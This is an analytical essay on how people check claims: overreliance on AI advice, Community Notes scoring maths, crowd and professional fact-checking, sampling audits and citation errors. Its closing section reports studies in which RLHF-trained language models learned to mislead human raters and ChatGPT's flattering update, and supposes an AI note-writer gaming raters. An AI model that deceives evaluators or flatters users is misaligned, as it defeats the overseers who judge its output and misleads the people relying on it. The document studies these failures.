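In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In an experiment with 400 people, a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both reduced overreliance in some settings, but generally didn't help people use good advice and reject bad advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising because they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Few studies have examined real organisations' chatbots, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to someone asking an airline about a refund.

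### Arguments for and against

Showing people both sides could counter one-sided searches and the habit of accepting the first plausible answer. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw arguments for and against a claim were much more accurate than those who saw the ordinary explanation when that explanation was wrong (56% against 35%), but less accurate when it was right (73% against 87%). Weighting these results by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for people who saw both sides, slightly below the 73% for people who read the paragraphs.

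An AI can often write a good argument for a false claim. In one experiment, ChatGPT argued for and against the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. It repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and said he was fifth when arguing against it. Readers need a source to tell that fifth is correct. Seeing both arguments did help when ChatGPT failed to defend the wrong side and both arguments reached the same conclusion.

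Jain and colleagues tested a similar display, in which the AI made a full case for each verdict. It didn't help people when the AI's usual verdict was right or hurt them when that verdict was wrong. The researchers suspect people may have ignored the display.

The strength of an AI's argument is a poor guide to the truth on disputed subjects too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and true arguments had no consistent advantage over false ones, although later corrections reversed the false arguments' effect. A tool that shows both sides should therefore give readers quotations they can check. It is not yet known whether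 this would reduce political bias in checking, because the experiments with paired arguments did not measure it.

### One claim at a time

Splitting an answer into separate claims should mean a reader has fewer details to compare at once. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits both an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then matches them. The tool marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

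Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one editing task and an interface with ordinary citations for another. They trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They appreciated the detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered and were short of time.

The result is disappointing, but it doesn't show that splitting fails. The study measured reliance by how much of the AI's text people changed, not by how many errors they caught. With only 26 people, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The result does suggest that marking every claim can use up the attention that splitting was meant to save. A tool could instead show one claim with its evidence, then show the next once the reader has decided.

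### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before they accept an AI's recommendation, often by asking for their own judgement first. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But in a study with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three such designs failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

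Prompts can also direct attention to a particular weakness. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks and reviewed the AI's plan for each request. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add cognitive load, but users thought a prompt that asked "what if" questions was more helpful. Participants in the capercaillie experiment likewise gave the AI explanations the highest average usefulness rating. A designer who chose features by user ratings could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

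Fact-checking tools should probably show people the evidence before asking for a judgement. Someone who judges a claim without a source can only use what they already know, and they might then defend their early answer. A tool could show the quotation, record the reader's judgement and only then reveal the AI's verdict, letting the reader reconsider if the two differ.

### Plausible features that still need a test

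The experiments reasonably support quoting the source and withholding the verdict. Several more specific design features follow from the limits of memory and attention, but the experiments didn't isolate the effects of those features.

For the invented claim about nurses' sick days, a tool could display the claim directly above the matching sentence from the source, along with the question "18% fewer than whom?" It could also highlight qualifiers in the source, such as "reported", that are missing from the claim. Both features depend on software finding the right sentence, and a reader who sees no highlight might assume that nothing is missing.

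A test could use the capercaillie article with small errors, such as swapping the 85% and the 37% or leaving out the word "artificial". One group would see the quoted sentences, another would also get a question about each link, and a third would have the whole article. The researchers should report the time taken, and should count false claims accepted separately from true claims rejected. They should also include some quotations that omit the key sentence, to see whether people notice and open the article.

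## Dividing checking among many people

An institution can spend more time on a claim than a reader would, ask several people to check it, or divide many claims among several people. Asking several people to check the same claim helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Professional fact-checkers

At PolitiFact, a reporter researches a claim, proposes one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and agrees on a rating with an editor. Two more editors then review the work, and the editors decide the verdict by majority vote. *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure and similar ones at FactCheck.org, where four people usually work on each item, and at Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check, where three do.

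PolitiFact's editors ask whether the claim can be read another way and how they have rated similar claims before. Asking these questions may well help them notice a qualifier that the reporter overlooked. But the editors start from the reporter's draft, so they will probably miss any crucial document that the reporter missed.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thorough investigation often takes many hours or even days. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median professional fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared, including the time before anyone picked the story for checking. Fact-checkers also have to leave most claims unchecked, and Chuai and colleagues note that fact-checkers favour plainly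 false claims over subtle ones.

How well organisations agree depends on how finely one compares their ratings. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, and found identical ratings for about 70% of them. After adjustment for minor differences in ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. However, claims that both organisations choose to check may be clearer than average, and the second to publish could have read the first one's article. In studies by Allen and colleagues and by Aslett and colleagues, professionals who rated the same news articles agreed much less.

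Fact-checkers have biases too. Soprano and colleagues listed 221 cognitive biases from the literature and judged that 39 could affect a fact-check, but they didn't observe anyone at work. Masotina, Musi and Yates (2024), in *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking*, asked nine fact-checkers and three journalists to think aloud while they chose an invented news story, researched it and wrote a report. The researchers saw signs of six biases, including confirmation bias. One participant chose a story because it brought recent fires to mind, which suggests that easily remembered topics get more attention. Neither study measured whether any of these biases led to a wrong verdict.

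Masotina and colleagues expect such biases to be stronger when fact-checkers are overloaded or short of time, as they often are. Roberts and Koliska, in *The toll of fighting misinformation*, call the work precarious. Many readers also suspect fact-checkers of political bias. In a survey that Chuai and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers were biased.

### When a majority does better than one person

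Suppose five people judge a claim independently and each has a probability p of being right. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 0.7, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. The majority is right more often than any single member because the few who are wrong are usually different people from one claim to the next.

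If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one person. People can make the same mistakes without ever talking to each other, simply because some claims fool nearly everyone. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the claims but only 30% of the time on the rest, which are false but plausible. Each person's average is still 70%, but a majority gains almost nothing:

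| | One person | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right on every claim, independent errors | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% right on easy claims, 30% on deceptive ones | 70% | 72% | 68% |
| Everyone makes the same errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, fifteen people do slightly worse than one. As the group grows, it becomes nearly certain to get the easy claims right and the deceptive ones wrong. Adding people therefore helps with random slips, such as misreading a line, but it can't make up for nobody having opened the source.

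### Lay crowds compared with fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues tested crowds on the 207 articles described earlier. The average rating from a small group of laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) write in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that experiments of this kind suggest groups as small as 15 can match professionals.

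This is impressive for people who saw only headlines and opening lines, but the professionals they were compared with often disagree with each other, so the standard is fairly low. The method also works only when a false article looks less plausible than a true one. A crowd could not tell from a headline whether diversionary feeding raised the capercaillie's breeding success by 35% or by some other amount.

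Crowds did less well in a harder test. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel and colleagues had ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting nor machine-learning models trained on the crowd's 12,883 judgements matched the professionals. Both methods worked best with answers from people who knew a lot about politics. Fresh stories may be harder for a crowd because people have had little chance to hear them debunked.

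Soprano and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople's labels correlated with experts' verdicts, but the quality of the labels depended strongly on people's backgrounds and politics. Balancing the two parties in the crowd cancels some partisan errors, but it doesn't help with a falsehood that suits neither side and sounds plausible to both.

Readers seem willing to accept a crowd's verdict. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones.

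### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes is the largest crowd-checking system in use. Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (scored 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte sets out the mathematics. A computer program predicts each rating with the formula

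predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The program infers f_u, the rater's position on a scale, from past ratings. In practice, this scale closely follows left and right in politics. The note's position on the same scale is f_n. When the rater and note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive, so the program predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and politics. To appear, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other tests.

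Suppose that 100 people rate two notes, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. Eighty raters are on side A, with an f_u of 0.6, and twenty are on side B, with an f_u of −0.6:

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from side A | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from side B | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| i_n | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
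| Shown? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the two sides give

0.95 = 0.3 + i_n + 0.6 × f_n

0.35 = 0.3 + i_n − 0.6 × f_n

Adding the equations cancels f_n and gives i_n = 0.35. The partisan note would win a simple vote, but its support comes mostly from side A, so X doesn't show it.

The program is also cautious about notes with few ratings. It treats every note as if it had already received about nine ratings that add nothing to its score. If a note's ratings average r above what the rest of the formula predicts, its score after k ratings is

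i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.45, like the bridging note, needs 72. This stops a handful of friends from getting a note approved on their own, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

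The system rewards agreement, which is only indirect evidence of truth. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Accuracy could easily be lower on subjects without an authoritative source.

Contributors are more likely to rate notes from the other political side as unhelpful, according to research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). A correct note that one side dislikes can therefore stay hidden. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted helpful notes.

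The rules may also make raters less independent. New contributors can write notes only after their ratings have matched enough final outcomes, and each mismatch counts against them. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that this may encourage people to rate notes the way they expect the majority to. If they do, a hundred ratings contain less information than a hundred independent judgements.

### Coverage, delay and effect on sharing

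According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study that counted posts instead of notes, in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one shown. Some of these posts were accurate and needed no note, so the figure overstates how many misleading posts go without one.

Writing and rating notes both take time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that a median of 10.4 hours passed before someone wrote a note on a health-related post, and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict. About 88% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict.

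By then, most people who will share the post have usually done so. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours for notes that X eventually showed, while posts with notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. Notes thus have a large effect on later sharing but a small effect overall:

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
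| Period of the posts | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Fewer reposts after the note appeared | 46.1% | 61.2% |
| Fewer reposts in total | 11.6% | 14.9% |

Neither team could assign notes at random, so both compared posts that had notes with similar posts for which X never showed the proposed notes. Their rough agreement is reassuring because they used different statistical methods and measured sharing over different periods.

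Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

These percentages also cover only posts that received a note. In the sample that Slaughter and colleagues studied, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note received one. If all the posts were equally popular, notes would have reduced reposts across the whole sample by only about 2% (16.9% of 11.6%). Posts with notes were probably more popular than the rest, because popular posts attract more raters, so the true reduction was probably larger.

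Notes also prompt some people to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that a note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. But being corrected doesn't seem to make people post fewer misleading claims later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable reduction when it compared 29,049 misleading posts that had notes with 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden.

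*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies and concludes that professionals earn more trust, while crowds are faster and can handle more posts. It recommends letting crowds find and annotate misleading posts while professionals review the most important ones. That seems sensible, but only five of the studies compared the two approaches directly.

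Many notes cite fact-checking articles, so crowds already rely on professionals to some extent. A professional's mistake can reappear in a note, and raters who see the link may take the cited article as independent confirmation.

Reusing notes would save work. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) found that 140 of 340 claims with notes on X also appeared on Bluesky, another social network. Almost half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was available. However, the researchers' automatic matching program was right for only 73% of a sample of its matches, so someone still has to check that the old verdict fits the new claim. One typical mistake was to attach a note about today's temperature to a post about tomorrow's forecast.

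### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

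X's own program is now the largest contributor to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. The number of notes displayed per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note from a human at all, so AI seems to be covering posts that people would have left alone.

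Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Ratings were about 10 percentage points higher for the AI notes among people in the political centre and on the left, but only about one point higher among people on the right.

X nevertheless displayed only 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which the scoring formula penalises. But across all AI writers, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

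All these figures measure approval, not how often AI notes are accurate. If one program writes half of the displayed notes, a mistake it tends to make could appear in many places at once. The raters are the main protection against this, but they now have less time for each note. Arora and colleagues found that note submissions grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

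X's program tries to save raters' time by deleting its own notes when their early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. That partly explains how it produced 52% of displayed notes from 22% of all ratings. Deleting notes this early also gives the first few raters a great deal of influence.

### Checking a random sample

When there are too many claims to check, an institution can check a random sample and use it to judge the rest. If a share p of the claims is wrong, and a checker catches each error with probability h, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is

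1 − (1 − p × h)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong, checking 20 claims without missing any errors gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. If checkers catch only 40% of errors, the chance falls to about 33%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 perfect checks, or 149 at the 40% catch rate.

A clean sample is much less reassuring when checkers miss errors. If 20 perfect checks find no errors, an institution can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 14%. If its checkers catch only 40% of errors, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 35%.

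The sample also underestimates the error rate unless the institution corrects for missed errors. If checkers find errors in 2% of claims and h, the share of errors they catch, is 40%, the true rate is 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%. An institution can measure h by secretly planting known errors, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

When two people check the same claims independently, the overlap between their lists gives another way to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose each finds 20 errors, and 8 are on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 20 errors, or 40%, so the second person's 20 errors are probably about 40% of the total. The total is then about 50, of which the two have found 32. This calculation also depends on independence. If both people catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate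 is too low.

### Citation errors in scientific papers

Science relies on readers trusting citations they haven't checked. When a paper cites a source that doesn't support its claim, researchers call this a quotation error, even if the paper never quotes the source directly. They measure how common these errors are by comparing a sample of citations with their sources.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations in medicine had a quotation error. Their newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. It estimates that 16.9% of citations have a quotation error and 8.0% have a major one. The analysis found no clear improvement over time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that authors have become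 more careful.

At these rates, a paper with 40 citations would contain about seven quotation errors on average, three of them major. A peer reviewer could find at least one by checking a few citations at random:

| | 5 citations checked | 20 citations checked |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, perfect checks | 60% | 98% |
| Any error, checks that catch 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Major error, perfect checks | 34% | 81% |
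| Major error, checks that catch 40% | 15% | 48% |

These chances are averages over many papers. Errors probably cluster in careless papers, so a reviewer would find them more easily there and less easily elsewhere. Even so, five careful checks would be a useful test of a paper and take far less time than checking all 40.

In these studies, as in any other sample, people decided whether each source supported the claim, so the estimate is too low if they missed errors and too high if they were stricter than a reasonable reader. The rates also varied a lot between studies, all of which come from medicine.

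A newer problem is AI-generated references to papers that don't exist. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* summarises an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Quotation errors are still thousands of times more common. They are also harder to find, because software can look up whether a paper exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it. Schneider and colleagues are working on language models that could do this reading (Schneider, 2025). If the models work well enough, journals could check every citation instead of a sample.

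### People who rate AI answers

Companies that build chatbots also depend on human checkers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a chatbot's answers. The company trains a second program to predict their ratings, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second program scores highly. The raters see only a sample of answers and usually have a few minutes for each.

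A scientific paper doesn't change because someone might check its citations, but a chatbot in training does change in response to its raters. If they approve a wrong answer because it looks convincing, training encourages more answers like it. Suppose a chatbot is right on 60% of questions, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones:

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that raters approve | All answers that raters approve |
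|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| The chatbot becomes more accurate | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| The chatbot becomes more convincing | 60% | 60% | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a more convincing chatbot can earn higher ratings than a more accurate one. Adding raters wouldn't solve the problem, because a wrong answer that fools 60% of individual raters fools a majority of five 68% of the time. Raters need more time, better evidence or help finding errors.

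*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that this can happen in practice. Wen and colleagues trained language models on human preferences in the standard way, without training them to deceive, and then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for computer programs. The models were small by today's standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller now.

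In a later study, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters in place of people, and training on preferences again made a small model's errors harder to spot. The problem has also appeared in ChatGPT, which millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

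Community Notes now has a similar arrangement. Miller and colleagues report that X's program includes one model trained on what people previously found helpful and another that predicts whether raters will approve a note. These raters have some advantages over people hired to rate answers. They can open the sources a note cites, and people on both sides of politics have to approve it. But if raters, like most readers, seldom open the sources, the program could learn to write notes that look well sourced whether or not the sources support them.

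X couldn't detect this by collecting more ratings of the same kind. It could instead give professional fact-checkers a random sample of displayed AI notes and as much time as they need. If they checked 300 notes and found nine wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.6%.
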